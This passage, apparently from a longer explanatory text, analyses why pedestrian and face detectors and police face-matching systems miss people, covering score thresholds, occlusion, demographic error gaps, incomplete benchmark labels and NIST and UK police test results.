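Most of the missed pedestrians had a box, but its score was too low to count as a detection. The true share is probably somewhat smaller, because a detector returns many boxes at a threshold of zero and some will fit a pedestrian by chance. YOLOv12-X has a 5.5% miss rate at that threshold, but it would be impractical in a car because false alarms would far outnumber real people.

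The same threshold also affects detectors differently. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 nearly doubles YOLOv12-X's miss rate but adds less than three percentage points to Cascade R-CNN's.

Older face detectors missed many faces even with a low detection threshold. Minaee and colleagues quote a survey from about 2015 in which detectors missed 15% to 20% of faces at a threshold low enough to allow around 1,000 false alarms.

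### What a threshold trades away

Suppose a set of photographs contains 100 faces, and an engineer tries one detector at two thresholds.

| Threshold | Faces found | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95 | 20 | 95 / 115 = 82.6% | 95% |
| Conservative | 78 | 1 | 78 / 79 = 98.7% | 78% |

The conservative threshold removes 19 false alarms but also discards good boxes around 17 faces. The detector may have drawn no boxes around the other five missed faces, or given their boxes even lower scores.

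Which setting is better depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let M be the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm, and suppose that a box with score s has a probability s of being right, which is true only if the scores are calibrated. Leaving the box out then costs s × M on average, and reporting it costs (1 − s) × F. Reporting is cheaper when

s > F / (F + M)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the detection threshold should be 0.5. If missing a pedestrian is 19 times as bad as braking for nothing, the threshold should be 0.05. It should be 0.95 when a false alarm is 19 times as bad as a miss.

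Research papers usually report average precision instead of results at one threshold. To compute it, the tester lowers the threshold step by step and multiplies each gain in recall by the precision at that step:

AP = (R₁ − 0) × P₁ + (R₂ − R₁) × P₂ + …

With only the two thresholds above, the average precision is 0.78 × 0.987 + 0.17 × 0.826 = 0.91. (A real calculation adds a term for each detection.) This figure is the same whichever threshold the engineer chooses, but the detector misses 5 faces in 100 at the lower threshold and 22 in 100 at the higher one.

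Average precision also depends only on the order of the scores. If the engineer halved every score, average precision would still be 0.91, but a product that reports only boxes scoring above 0.5 would report no faces.

A low average precision doesn't always mean missed faces either, because a box that fits badly counts as both a miss and a false alarm. *InfantFace* (2026) reports average precision for three standard face detectors, MTCNN, SCRFD and DSFD. When an overlap of 0.5 was enough to count as a match, they scored 0.98 to 0.99 on VGGFace2, a public set of face photographs, and 0.77 to 0.87 on the celebrity photographs of CelebA. Averaged over stricter overlap requirements up to 0.95, the scores were 0.82 to 0.90 on VGGFace2 and 0.17 to 0.23 on CelebA. The detectors must have found most of the CelebA faces to score as they did at 0.5, so CelebA's boxes probably cover a different area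 around the face than the detectors' boxes do.

The same three detectors had trouble with newborns in hospital. They all scored lower than the paper's own detector, which reached 0.87 before any training on hospital images.

### Small, hidden, dim and crowded

Small faces are hard for detectors that start from template boxes. The original Faster R-CNN templates measure 128, 256 and 512 pixels. A face 32 pixels wide fills only a sixteenth of the smallest template, so the intersection over union of the two is at most about 0.06.

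Smaller templates help, but only if they are close enough together. Suppose their centres are 16 pixels apart in each direction. In the worst case, a face's centre is 8 pixels from the nearest template's centre both horizontally and vertically. Their overlap, measured as intersection over union, is then 0.78 if face and template are both 128 pixels wide, but only 0.14 if both are 16 pixels wide. Training typically treats a template as an example of a face only if the overlap is large enough, so small faces can have very few templates trained to detect them. Minaee and colleagues describe a detector, FaceBoxes, that adds small templates to even out the coverage, which significantly improved its recall on small faces.

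Templates explain only some of the misses. CSP predicts each person's centre and size without templates, yet it had no usable box for 12.6% of the European pedestrians, a higher share than for six of the other seven detectors. A small face also has few pixels, and pooling layers shrink it further, so even a box in the right place may get a low score.

Google's *Face Detection*, an undated guide to one of the company's own models, puts the smallest detectable face at about 10 pixels between the pupils. This limit depends on the number of pixels, not the face's share of the picture. The model found 93% of faces that filled less than 1% of the image and 91% of those that filled more than half. According to the guide, the model may also miss a face that takes up more than 90% of the picture's height or width.

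Hiding part of a person mostly lowers the detector's confidence score for the box it draws, and less often stops it from drawing one. In the European street scenes, Cascade R-CNN missed pedestrians with a hidden right knee more often than other pedestrians, by 1.6 percentage points when boxes with any score counted and by 9.6 points at a score threshold of 0.5. Averaged over the eight detectors at a threshold of 0.25, the miss rate was 21.1 points higher when a joint in the lower body was hidden, compared with 12.2 points for the upper body and 4.7 for the head.

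These figures don't isolate the effect of each joint, because a person behind a parked car, for example, usually has both knees and both ankles hidden. The small figure for the head may also be misleading, because Khoshkdahan and colleagues count a nose as hidden when the person faces away from the camera, and people seen from behind were the easiest to detect.

Pose affects the detection of ordinary pedestrians as well as overturned buses. The detectors' miss rate was 6.8 points higher for people standing with their legs together than for people with their legs apart or bent. It was also 3.0 points higher for people seen from the side than for people seen from the front, and 6.3 points higher than for people seen from behind. This matters because someone crossing in front of a car is usually side-on to it. For YOLOv12-X, the gap between the two leg positions was 4.6 points when every box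 was counted and 14.8 points at a score threshold of 0.5, so pose, too, mainly lowers scores. According to Google's guide, a detector may miss a face when the head turns more than 90 degrees away or tilts more than 45 degrees.

Darkness reduces the contrast between a person and the background. In *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on photographs taken by day and by night. In the revised version of their study, the detectors missed an average of 18.8% of adults by day and 37.7% at night. The increase varied widely between detectors. Faster R-CNN, a general detector, missed 4.5% by day and 7.3% at night, while ALFNet, which specialises in pedestrians, missed 26.5% and 65.1%. ALFNet's training set, CityPersons, contains only daytime scenes, so unfamiliar images, rather than too little light, may account for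 much of its increase.

Crowds combine small faces with hidden ones, and non-maximum suppression may also delete a correct, high-scoring box as a duplicate of its neighbour. If two face boxes have the same size and one is shifted sideways by a fraction d of its width, then

intersection over union = (1 − d) / (1 + d)

With an overlap limit of 0.4, non-maximum suppression deletes the lower-scoring of two equal-sized boxes when they are offset sideways by less than 43% of their width. A face two-thirds hidden behind another is offset by only 33%, which gives an overlap of 0.5, so the detector can miss it at any score threshold. A higher limit would keep both faces but would also keep more duplicate boxes around the same face.

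*Weave Mamba Fusion* (2026) used that limit, with a score threshold of 0.5, to compare two small face detectors on the hardest part of WIDER FACE, a standard test collection with many crowd scenes. In the paper's pictures of crowds, the older detector, EResFD, missed small and hidden faces and reported faces that weren't there. The new one, WeaveFace, found most of the missed faces and avoided the false alarms. A better detector can therefore reduce both kinds of error at once, which changing the threshold can't do, though a few chosen pictures don't show how often this happens.

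*Face Density as a Proxy for Data Complexity* (2026) counted the boxes from three ready-made detectors and compared the totals with the true numbers of people. The error grew with the number of faces for all three detectors on both image collections. This alone doesn't prove that faces in crowds are harder to find, because a detector that misses one face in ten at any crowd size will be off by 0.2 on average in a picture of two people and by 2 in a picture of twenty. Counting can also hide misses, since a false alarm cancels out a missed face in the total.

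### Faces that aren't photographs of people

Borji's D2O collection, with its drawings and strange objects, includes 289 pictures of odd faces. Google's MediaPipe detector found a face in 50.5% of them, Microsoft's Azure service in 45.3%, Face++ in 23.9% and the detector in the free software library OpenCV in 23.2%. The count was lenient, because a detector needed only one box that overlapped any face in the picture by at least 0.5. In most failures, the detector missed the face altogether.

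With so few pictures, MediaPipe's lead over Azure is about 15 images and could be luck. The gap between those two and the others is too large to be luck.

The scores are good evidence that detectors of the time performed badly on unusual and artistic faces. They don't show how often the same detectors miss people in ordinary photographs, and Borji acknowledges that the collection contains many abstract and artistic images. Whether a miss is a mistake depends on the product, since ignoring a drawn face is wrong for an app that sorts cartoons but reasonable for a phone that unlocks for its owner's face. Borji also scored only the boxes that the services returned, so the results don't separate faces for which the detector produced no box from faces whose box fell below the supplier's threshold.

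Results for other categories depended on how specific the answer had to be. Microsoft's object detector labelled a giraffe "giraffe" in 30 of 138 pictures, or 22%. In another 61, it drew a box around the animal and labelled it "mammal" or "animal". Counting those broader labels as correct raises the figure to 66%.

On 576 pictures of hybrid animals, camouflage and other oddities, the same detector returned nothing 55% of the time, and it gave a label matching one of Borji's in only 8.5% of the pictures. Microsoft's tagging service, which lists what is in a picture without locating it, always returned tags, and at least one matched in 46% of the pictures. The company's software could therefore recognise something in some of the pictures where the detector returned nothing, so some of those failures must come from the harder task of locating objects or from a stricter threshold.

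### Noise, and whose faces it hides

Dooley, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection*, tested six face detectors on a much larger scale. Three were commercial services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and three were academic models. They altered each of 66,662 photographs from four collections with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at five strengths, producing 5,066,312 images including the originals.

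The collections had no face boxes suitable as a standard, so the test treated each detector's output on the clean photograph as correct and compared its output on the altered copies against that. The test therefore measures how much noise changes a detector's output, not how accurate the detector is. Missing a face in the clean photograph and again in every noisy copy doesn't lower a detector's score, but the score falls if the detector reports a face on a curtain in the clean photograph and noise removes that false alarm.

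The score is also sensitive to small shifts in a box's position, because it is the mean of average precision at ten overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. A box of the right size that sits a tenth of its width to one side of the correct position has an overlap of 0.9 / 1.1 = 0.82. It fails three of the ten thresholds, even though no user would call that a miss.

Noise changed the results most for older people. In every collection, every detector did worse on the oldest group than on the middle-aged. Detectors did worse on faces that annotators perceived as masculine than on those perceived as feminine in 19 of the 24 combinations of detector and collection, and better in four. In the only collection that recorded skin type and lighting, all six detectors were less stable on darker skin, and five were less stable in dim light.

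The difference by skin type was consistent but small, with odds ratios of around 1.1 at most. If lighter-skinned faces scored 70%, an odds ratio of 1.1 would put darker-skinned faces at 68%. The gap disappeared in dimly lit photographs. Dooley and colleagues suggest that it may come from pixel brightness, but if so, one might expect poor light to widen it. The commercial services were more stable overall than the academic models, but their differences between groups were no smaller.

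### Missed people, by age and skin tone

Researchers need boxes drawn by people to find out whose faces a detector misses in clean photographs. In *WIDER-FAIR*, Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) labeled perceived ethnicity and sex in 16,256 images from WIDER FACE. They left out images with extremely small, blurred or hidden faces and balanced the difficulty of the test images across groups. The YOLOv5 detector they trained missed Black people's faces more often than other people's.

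They also retrained the detector with one group left out each time. The table gives the share of faces found.

| Group left out of training | Asian | Black | Indian | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 92.0% | 85.7% | 91.5% | 89.5% |
| Black | 91.1% | 83.5% | 92.0% | 90.0% |
| Indian | 90.8% | 86.5% | 92.0% | 89.4% |

Leaving Black faces out of training lowered recall on them by two or three points compared with the other two versions. But a shortage of training examples can't explain the whole gap. The detector trained without Indian faces found 92.0% of them, a higher share than for any other group, and the one trained without Asian faces found 92.0% of Asian faces.

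The size of the gap is uncertain because one person assigned all the labels and the experiment covered only one detector. In a separate experiment, the detector found 76.0% of women's faces and 73.0% of men's. Dooley and colleagues found a difference in the same direction. Google reports gaps of less than three points by skin tone, gender presentation and age for its own model.

*Bias Behind the Wheel*, a study of pedestrian detectors by Li and colleagues, reports similar average miss rates for darker-skinned people (29.7%) and lighter-skinned people (30.2%) in its October 2024 revision. At night, the detectors missed lighter-skinned people 3.2 percentage points more often, but the difference was not statistically significant. Three general detectors did differ significantly by skin tone, missing lighter-skinned people 2.2 to 3.9 points more often. The 2023 version, published under a different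 title, had reported that detectors missed darker-skinned people 7.5 points more often, with the gap growing from 7.1 points by day to 9.9 at night.

The revised study therefore doesn't support the original study's title. But these figures come from one collection with 789 darker-skinned pedestrians, so they don't rule out that skin tone sometimes matters.

The finding that detectors miss children more often than adults held after the revision. On average, the eight detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults, and the miss rate was significantly higher for children in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and collection. The ratio between the two rates was largest for the more accurate detectors. Faster R-CNN missed 26.1% of children, five times its 5.2% miss rate for adults.

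The detectors probably missed children more often than adults because children appear smaller in images. Children's bounding boxes tended to be small, and so did those of the pedestrians the detectors missed. But Li and colleagues compared only the distributions of box sizes, which doesn't rule out other causes, such as a shortage of children in the training images. Comparing detection rates for children and adults who appear equally tall in the picture would be a better test.

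At night the average miss rate for children rose to 63.2%, though the night scenes contain only about 70 children. The detectors also missed more women than men at night (36.6% against 33.2%), with no real difference by day. These rates are for single photographs. A moving car's camera takes many pictures of the same child, so a detector should be less likely to miss the child in all of them.

### Objects that nobody labelled

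A miss rate is reliable only if the test set's boxes cover every object. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled four standard detection datasets, two of everyday scenes (COCO and Pascal VOC) and two of streets (KITTI and Cityscapes). In three rounds, annotators marked every object they could see and added any that earlier annotators had overlooked. Other annotators drew the boxes, and at least 11 people judged what each box contained. Experts then searched a sample of the images for objects that were still unlabelled.

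| Dataset | Original boxes | New boxes | Objects missing from the original labels | Objects missing from the new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (validation images) | 36,781 | 51,487 | 13.1% | 6.1% |
| Pascal VOC | 31,561 | 34,262 | 18.6% | 9.3% |
| KITTI | 39,597 | 63,348 | 41.5% | 11.6% |
| Cityscapes | 62,649 | 65,856 | 11.1% | 3.8% |

The new labels contain 40% more boxes than the originals on COCO and 8.6% more on Pascal VOC. If 13.1% of the COCO objects had been missing, adding them all would have raised the count by only 15%. The rest of the COCO increase probably comes from groups, such as crowds, which the original labels treat as one item and the new ones split into individuals.

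Most of the newly labelled objects are small or doubtful. When Penquitt and colleagues counted only objects at least 40 pixels tall that annotators identified with high agreement, the number missing from COCO's labels fell from 16,219 to 2,685, equal to 7.3% of the number originally labelled. For Pascal VOC, it fell from 3,654 to 761, or 2.4%.

Missing labels can make a detector look worse than it is, because finding an unlabelled cup counts as a false alarm, or better than it is, because overlooking the cup doesn't count as a miss. On COCO and Pascal VOC, the uncounted misses had the larger effect. With the new labels, the average precision of Grounding DINO, a detector that takes category names as text, fell from 56.9% to 52.1% on COCO and from 80.0% to 73.8% on Pascal VOC. All the other detectors scored lower too, but their ranking barely changed.

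Missing labels can also affect what a detector learns. KITTI's original labels mark some regions, many of them full of objects, as areas to ignore. When new labels included those objects, the score of RT-DETR, which had trained on KITTI, dropped from 78.5% to 27.3%. Grounding DINO's score rose from 29.2% to 39.4%, probably because many of its apparent false alarms had been correct. Penquitt and colleagues suggest that the detectors trained on KITTI had adapted to the original labels. Such a detector may have learned to give real cars low confidence because similar cars had no boxes in the training data.

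### Removing a label

The most conservative setting removes a category altogether. In 2015 the software engineer Jacky Alciné found that Google's new Photos app had labelled pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". Google said it was "appalled and genuinely sorry", according to PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023), and stopped the app from labelling anything as a gorilla.

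The cost formula explains why a company might remove the label. If labelling a person as a gorilla is a million times worse than failing to find a picture of a gorilla, the threshold should be 0.999999. But classifiers sometimes make mistakes with very high confidence, so no threshold below 1 could rule out a repeat. Without the label, the app can't make that mistake, but its recall for gorillas is zero, and its precision is undefined because it never reports one.

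Tests of the app suggest a deliberate block on certain names rather than an inability to tell apes from other things. In an early test by WIRED, searches for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" gave no results, but "baboon", "gibbon", "marmoset" and "orangutan" worked well. WIRED also uploaded 20 photographs of chimpanzees and gorillas, and some came up in searches for "forest" or "jungle", so the app had evidently analysed them.

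The gap had widened by 2023, when The New York Times tested the photo apps of Google, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft on 44 images (the AI Incident Database reproduces the article). Google Photos found cats, kangaroos and most other animals, but it returned nothing for gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, although the collection included all of them. The only primates Google's and Apple's apps could find were lemurs.

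Google has since introduced Ask Photos, a search feature based on its Gemini models. ARY News' *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature* reports complaints from June 2026 about its accuracy, including trouble finding a photo of a monkey at the zoo. Users were also unhappy with its searches for other things, so we can't tell from the monkey complaint whether Google still blocks the word or the new search works badly.

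## Why face matching fails to recognise known people

Even after a detector finds a face, a matching system can fail to recognise someone whose photograph it holds. Often the person's photograph is the closest match in the collection, but its similarity score is below the threshold. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the algorithm behind the UK's Police National Database. The laboratory used clear pictures of 401 volunteers to search a collection of about 180,000 photographs. The right photograph came first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, but with a threshold of 0.9, the algorithm missed the volunteer in 8.1% of searches.

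### From a detected face to a similarity score

Matching can go wrong as early as alignment, which depends on finding the eyes. In the police database test, staff had to recheck 28 pictures with odd results and mark the eyes by hand. The software had found no eyes in some of them and had matched a small face in the background in others.

To compare the feature vectors of two faces, a and b, systems commonly use the cosine of the angle between them:

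similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|)

where |a| and |b| are the lengths of the vectors. The result is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* how ArcFace, a popular training method, arranges these vectors. It treats each person in the training set as a category with a central direction. Suppose a photograph's vector lies 40 degrees from the right person's centre and 60 degrees from someone else's. ArcFace adds a margin, say 30 degrees, to the correct angle before it computes the loss. This raises the correct angle to 70 degrees, which is more than 60, so the loss stays high and training keeps pulling the vector towards the right centre.

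In use, the system compares photographs with each other, not with these centres. Two photographs of one person may lie on opposite sides of that person's centre, each 40 degrees from it and so 80 degrees from each other. Their cosine similarity is only 0.17, so the system may fail to match them even though each is closer to that person's centre than to any other.

Face matching algorithms score how similar two faces are, on a scale that depends on the developer. The score is not the probability that the faces match. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), a guide from the US standards institute that runs the main public tests of face matching, mentions scales of 0 to 1, 0 to 100 and 300 to 10,000. A threshold that works for one algorithm is therefore no guide to the right threshold for another. Essex Police said it would set its street cameras' threshold at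 0.6 or above to treat groups equally. A campaign group objected that this figure came from tests of a different company's algorithm, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial*.

### Four error rates

Comparing two photographs and searching a gallery, or collection of known people, can each go wrong in two ways, which NIST defines as follows.

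| Error | Comparing two photographs | Searching a gallery |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting the wrong person | False match rate: the share of pairs showing different people that reach the threshold | False alarm rate: the share of searches for people not in the gallery that return anyone at or above the threshold |
| Missing the right person | False non-match rate: the share of pairs showing one person that score below the threshold | Miss rate: the share of searches for people in the gallery that don't return them at or above the threshold |

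The police database test measured both kinds of error at five thresholds.

| Threshold | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% |

Raising the match threshold from 0.85 to 0.90 removes the last few false alarms but triples the misses. An airport boarding gate needs a threshold because otherwise every search would return somebody, but detectives can do without one if they are willing to look through the closest matches themselves.

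No threshold works for some people. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, tested an NEC algorithm on a group that included identical twins. Photographs of one twin scored 0.7 to 0.8 against those of the other, which is typical for two pictures of the same person. The algorithm still ranked the right twin first every time, but if only one twin were in the gallery, a search for the other would raise a false alarm at the usual threshold of 0.6.

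### Why large galleries need conservative thresholds

A search compares one face with everyone in the gallery, so small error rates add up. With a false match rate of one in 100,000, a search of 1.6 million faces returns about 16 wrong people on average. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is

false alarm rate = 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

where f is the false match rate and N the number of faces in the gallery. NIST compares search algorithms at a false alarm rate of 0.3%. For a gallery of 1.6 million, this requires a false match rate of about two per billion, some 5,000 times lower than one in 100,000. For 12 million faces, it requires one in four billion.

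These are rough figures. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* points out that some algorithms don't search by making N separate comparisons. False matches also cluster, which makes the formula too pessimistic, because several false matches in one search cause only one false alarm. In Mansfield's test, for example, one volunteer scored above 0.6 against five different people in the gallery.

As a gallery grows, keeping false alarms at 0.3% means raising the match threshold, which increases misses. Biometric Update's *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality* reports that the median miss rate across algorithms in NIST's September 2026 results was 0.61% with 640,000 people in the gallery, 1.24% with 3 million, 2.58% with 6 million and 10.34% with 12 million. A SenseTime algorithm had a much lower miss rate, but it also rose, from about 0.06% to 1.95%.

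The last jump is surprisingly steep, since doubling the gallery only halves the allowable false match rate. Errors in the gallery's records may contribute. If a few people are enrolled under two identities, a search for someone supposedly absent finds a real photograph of that person, and the test counts it as a false alarm. Enough of these cases would raise the threshold so far that it also rejects many genuine matches.

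Operators can avoid part of the problem by comparing each face against fewer people. US Customs and Border Protection, for example, builds small galleries of the travellers it expects.

### Booking photographs, kiosks and profiles

The kind of photograph can matter more than the choice of algorithm. The table shows the lowest miss rates for comparing two photographs in NIST's October and November 2026 results, as reported in Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 face verification results reveal wide accuracy gaps across applications*.

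| Photographs compared | False match rate | Lowest false non-match rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two police booking photographs | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% |
| Visa application and border crossing | 1 in a million | 0.14% |
| Two border crossings | 1 in a million | 0.28% |
| Self-service kiosk and border crossing | 1 in a million | 3.72% |

On booking photographs, algorithms from four developers missed 0.20% of genuine matches, and those from another 12 missed 0.21%. On kiosk photographs, most of the leading algorithms missed between 3.7% and 4.2%. The kiosk test uses a stricter false match rate than the booking test, but that doesn't explain the gap, because the visa test uses the same strict rate. SenseTime's algorithm missed 0.15% of genuine matches in the visa test and 3.72% in the kiosk test, about 25 times the rate. Travellers at a kiosk may not be facing the camera, and the lighting varies.

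Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026) lists a far better September result of 0.53% on kiosk photographs, from a Sparktex algorithm. The later article names SenseTime as the leader and doesn't mention Sparktex, so it is unclear whether that result still stands.

Turning the head all the way to the side causes even more misses. According to Biometric Update's *Idemia PS face biometrics score high accuracy at scale*, the newest algorithm from the French company Idemia missed 0.05% of people when it compared a frontal booking photograph with 1.6 million others. It missed 0.55% with webcam pictures and 7.50% with profile photographs. NIST limits false alarms to 0.3% of searches in these tests. Idemia ranked first in the frontal test but 26th with profiles, so the best current algorithms miss well under 7.50% of people in profile.

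### When the image holds too little

Better algorithms can't recover details that the camera never recorded. Biometric Update's *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores* describes a Johns Hopkins University study of blurred and distant faces. The researchers improved recognition on several test sets, but faces smaller than about 8 by 8 pixels often had too little texture or shape for a reliable match. Extreme poses, motion blur, air turbulence and heavily covered faces also still caused errors.

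Checking the quality of each photograph and asking for a new one if it is poor does not prevent every miss, because quality scores are bad at predicting which photographs will fail. NIST tests the scores by setting a threshold at which 15 accurate algorithms miss 1% of genuine matches, then discarding the 1% of images with the lowest quality scores. A perfect scoring method would leave no misses, but some of the images that cause misses get good scores. In a similar test with kiosk photographs, discarding the worst-rated 20% still left some misses.

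Filtering photographs by quality score also rejects many usable ones. When the US Department of Homeland Security tested OFIQ, an open-source quality tool, with 16 commercial matching systems, the systems recognised many faces that OFIQ had rated very low. The UN refugee agency found that 23.7% of its enrolled photographs fell below one possible cut-off, but about 90% of those would still work for matching. European agencies report a more encouraging link between quality scores and misses in visa records, but they have not published the evaluation.

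Face matching can also fail when a sharp photograph is out of date. NIST (2019) attributed most of the remaining misses in gallery searches to ageing over many years, facial injuries and poor images. In at least 5% of images, the right person often came first but with a score so low that a human had to decide. In the refugee agency's data, the age of the photograph was the second most useful predictor of the match score, after image quality. Biometric Update's *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* reports that NIST is adding search tests with longer gaps between photographs, which should provide current figures for ageing.

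### Recognising people in the street

Police forces also run live systems that compare passers-by with a watchlist, a gallery of wanted people. In 2022, volunteers walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff about 4,000 times in total. The laboratory later used pictures of the same volunteers in its database test. Mansfield ran NEC's algorithm on the video, and the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports results for a newer rival on the same footage. Both tests used a watchlist of about 180,000 faces. The two algorithms use unrelated threshold scales.

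| Algorithm | Threshold | Known people missed | False alerts for people not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 0.64 | 21% | 0.00% |
| NEC | 0.60 | 15% | 0.25% |
| NEC | 0.56 | 6% | 1.15% |
| Corsight | 63 | 16.9% | 0.00% |
| Corsight | 55 | 10.7% | 0.17% |
| Corsight | 45 | 6.2% | 1.20% |

NEC's algorithm ranked the right person first every time when tested on still photographs of the same volunteers with no threshold. The threshold explains many of the misses in the street, but not all. Even with the threshold at 40, Corsight's algorithm missed 4.6% of known people and gave false alerts for 2.9% of passes.

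Crowds hide faces from the camera. NEC's algorithm missed 9% of volunteers when up to 70 people a minute were walking towards the camera, and 15% when there were more. On the busiest day, it missed 23% of volunteers shorter than 170 cm and 9% of taller ones. The miss rate was higher for volunteers under 21 (16%), partly because most of the teenagers took part on that crowded day.

Misses also depend on the filter that decides which faces are clear enough to compare. When Mansfield let NEC's system accept less clear and less frontal faces at a match threshold of 0.60, misses fell from 15% to 11% and false alerts rose from 0.25% to 0.30%. Lowering the threshold to 0.58 instead would have reduced misses to 12% and raised false alerts to 0.48%.

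Corsight's results also show that a larger watchlist leads to more misses when the false alert rate is kept similar. With 18,000 faces and a threshold of 50, the laboratory expects one false alert in about 1,900 passes and a miss rate of 8.3%. With 180,000 faces, a similar false alert rate requires a threshold of 60, which raises the miss rate to 13.3%. The comparison is approximate because the false alert rate at 60 is based on only two alerts.

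Face matching probably misses a larger share of known people in real use than in either test, because the volunteers were told to walk through the cameras' field of view and not to look down at their phones.

### One threshold, different error rates

A face matching system normally uses the same threshold for everyone, but similarity scores can run higher in some groups than in others. Suppose the scores for pairs of different people are normally distributed in two groups with the same spread, but the second group's average is half a standard deviation higher. If the threshold is two standard deviations above the first group's average, the false match rates are 2.3% and 6.7%, a ratio of about three. At four standard deviations, they are 0.003% and 0.023%, a ratio of about seven. Raising the threshold therefore reduces false matches in both groups but widens the relative gap between them.

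False matches and misses tend to have different causes. According to NIST, false match rates can differ between groups even with excellent photographs, for instance because a group was under-represented in the training images. Differences in miss rates depend strongly on how the photographs were taken, for example with poor lighting for dark skin or a camera at the wrong height for very tall or short people.

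In an example from NIST's guide, one algorithm's false alarm rate was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and about 19 times as high for West African women. Part of the gap comes from the gallery, which held 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. If nearly all false matches are within a group, dividing by group size changes the ratios to about 60 and 50. The algorithm was therefore about as bad at telling West African women apart as East Asian women, even though the raw rates for the two groups differed about tenfold.

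Most algorithms share this pattern, though not always to this degree. In the September 2026 results for comparing two photographs, false match rates were highest for people from West Africa in 97.3% of algorithms, for women in 98.8% and for people aged 65 or over in 98.2%. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to give an overall false match rate of 3 in 100,000. It summarises the inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all groups have the same rate and approaches 1 if one group has all the false matches. The median across algorithms was 0.62 and the lowest was 0.25. With only two groups, 0.62 would mean that one had about four times the false match rate of the other.

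Changing the threshold can replace one inequality with another. The police database test shows this for three ethnic groups.

| Group | False alarms at 0.80 | Misses at 0.80 | False alarms at 0.90 | Misses at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 4.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| Black | 5.5% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 13.1% |
| White | 0.04% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 8.7% |

At a match threshold of 0.80, the false alarm rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. At 0.90, there were no false alarms, but the algorithm missed Black volunteers six times as often as Asian ones. The differences were smaller at 0.85, where false alarms were at most 0.6% and misses at most 3.2% in any of the three groups.

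UK police briefly raised the threshold of their database search to reduce differences between groups. Documents quoted in Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* describe a significant reduction in bias, but forces complained that the searches had become much less useful. The Home Office has since chosen an Idemia algorithm for a new national service. Its *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's tests says that some settings combine high accuracy with no significant differences between groups.

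A test can find "no significant difference" because it had too few errors to compare. The laboratory considers Corsight's algorithm equitable at a threshold of 55, but only three volunteers caused false alerts at that setting. At a threshold of 50, ten volunteers did, and the differences became significant, with a false alert rate of 2.67% for Black women and zero for White volunteers. At 55, the algorithm recognised Black men most often (94%) and White men least often (86%), a difference the laboratory judged not significant. Essex Police (2026) says a separate Cambridge study found the algorithm's higher success with Black men statistically significant.

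Training on equal numbers of photographs from each group doesn't fully solve the problem. Linghu and colleagues argue that balancing mainly shifts the groups' average scores, whereas false matches come from the few highest-scoring pairs of different people. Their method adds a training loss that pushes apart the most similar-looking people within each group, and they report smaller differences between groups without a large drop in accuracy. Setting a separate threshold for each group would be simpler, but it would require knowing or guessing each person's group.

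### People who check the matches

Many organisations have a person review each match before acting on it. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, tested how well 801 untrained volunteers could do this. Each volunteer judged 12 pairs of high-quality photographs. Nine pairs showed different people whom a commercial algorithm had falsely matched, and three showed the same person. The researchers chose the highest-scoring false matches from each of three ranges of strictness.

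False matches are harder for reviewers to spot when the threshold is strict, because it lets through only people who look very alike. Reviewers accepted 8.5% of the false matches at false match rates between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, about 10% between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, and 21% between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million.

A stricter threshold still leaves fewer false matches after human review, even though reviewers accept a larger share of those that remain. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, a million comparisons of different people produce 1,000 false matches, of which reviewers would accept roughly 90 at the measured rates. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, the same comparisons produce ten, of which reviewers would accept about two.

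Reviewers also miss genuine matches. They accepted only 67% of the pairs that showed the same person, although the algorithms had scored these pairs above every false match in the test. Reviewers would probably accept more genuine matches in ordinary work, because the researchers counted "not sure" as a rejection and chose the lowest-scoring genuine pairs above the strictest threshold. Trained examiners would probably do better too.

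The choice of algorithm also affected the reviewers' decisions. In the strictest range, they accepted about 29% of one algorithm's false matches and about 17% of another's, although the algorithms were similarly accurate. But each figure comes from only three pairs of faces, so a different selection could change the order.

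## What multimodal models still get wrong in simple images

A multimodal model can read a sign, count chairs or describe a face when asked. It answers in ordinary sentences, so its visual errors come without the box or score that a detector provides. These models trail the best classifiers on ImageNet, and many lose accuracy on silhouettes, but they also make mistakes on tasks that seem easier, such as counting or following a line.

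### How a picture reaches a language model

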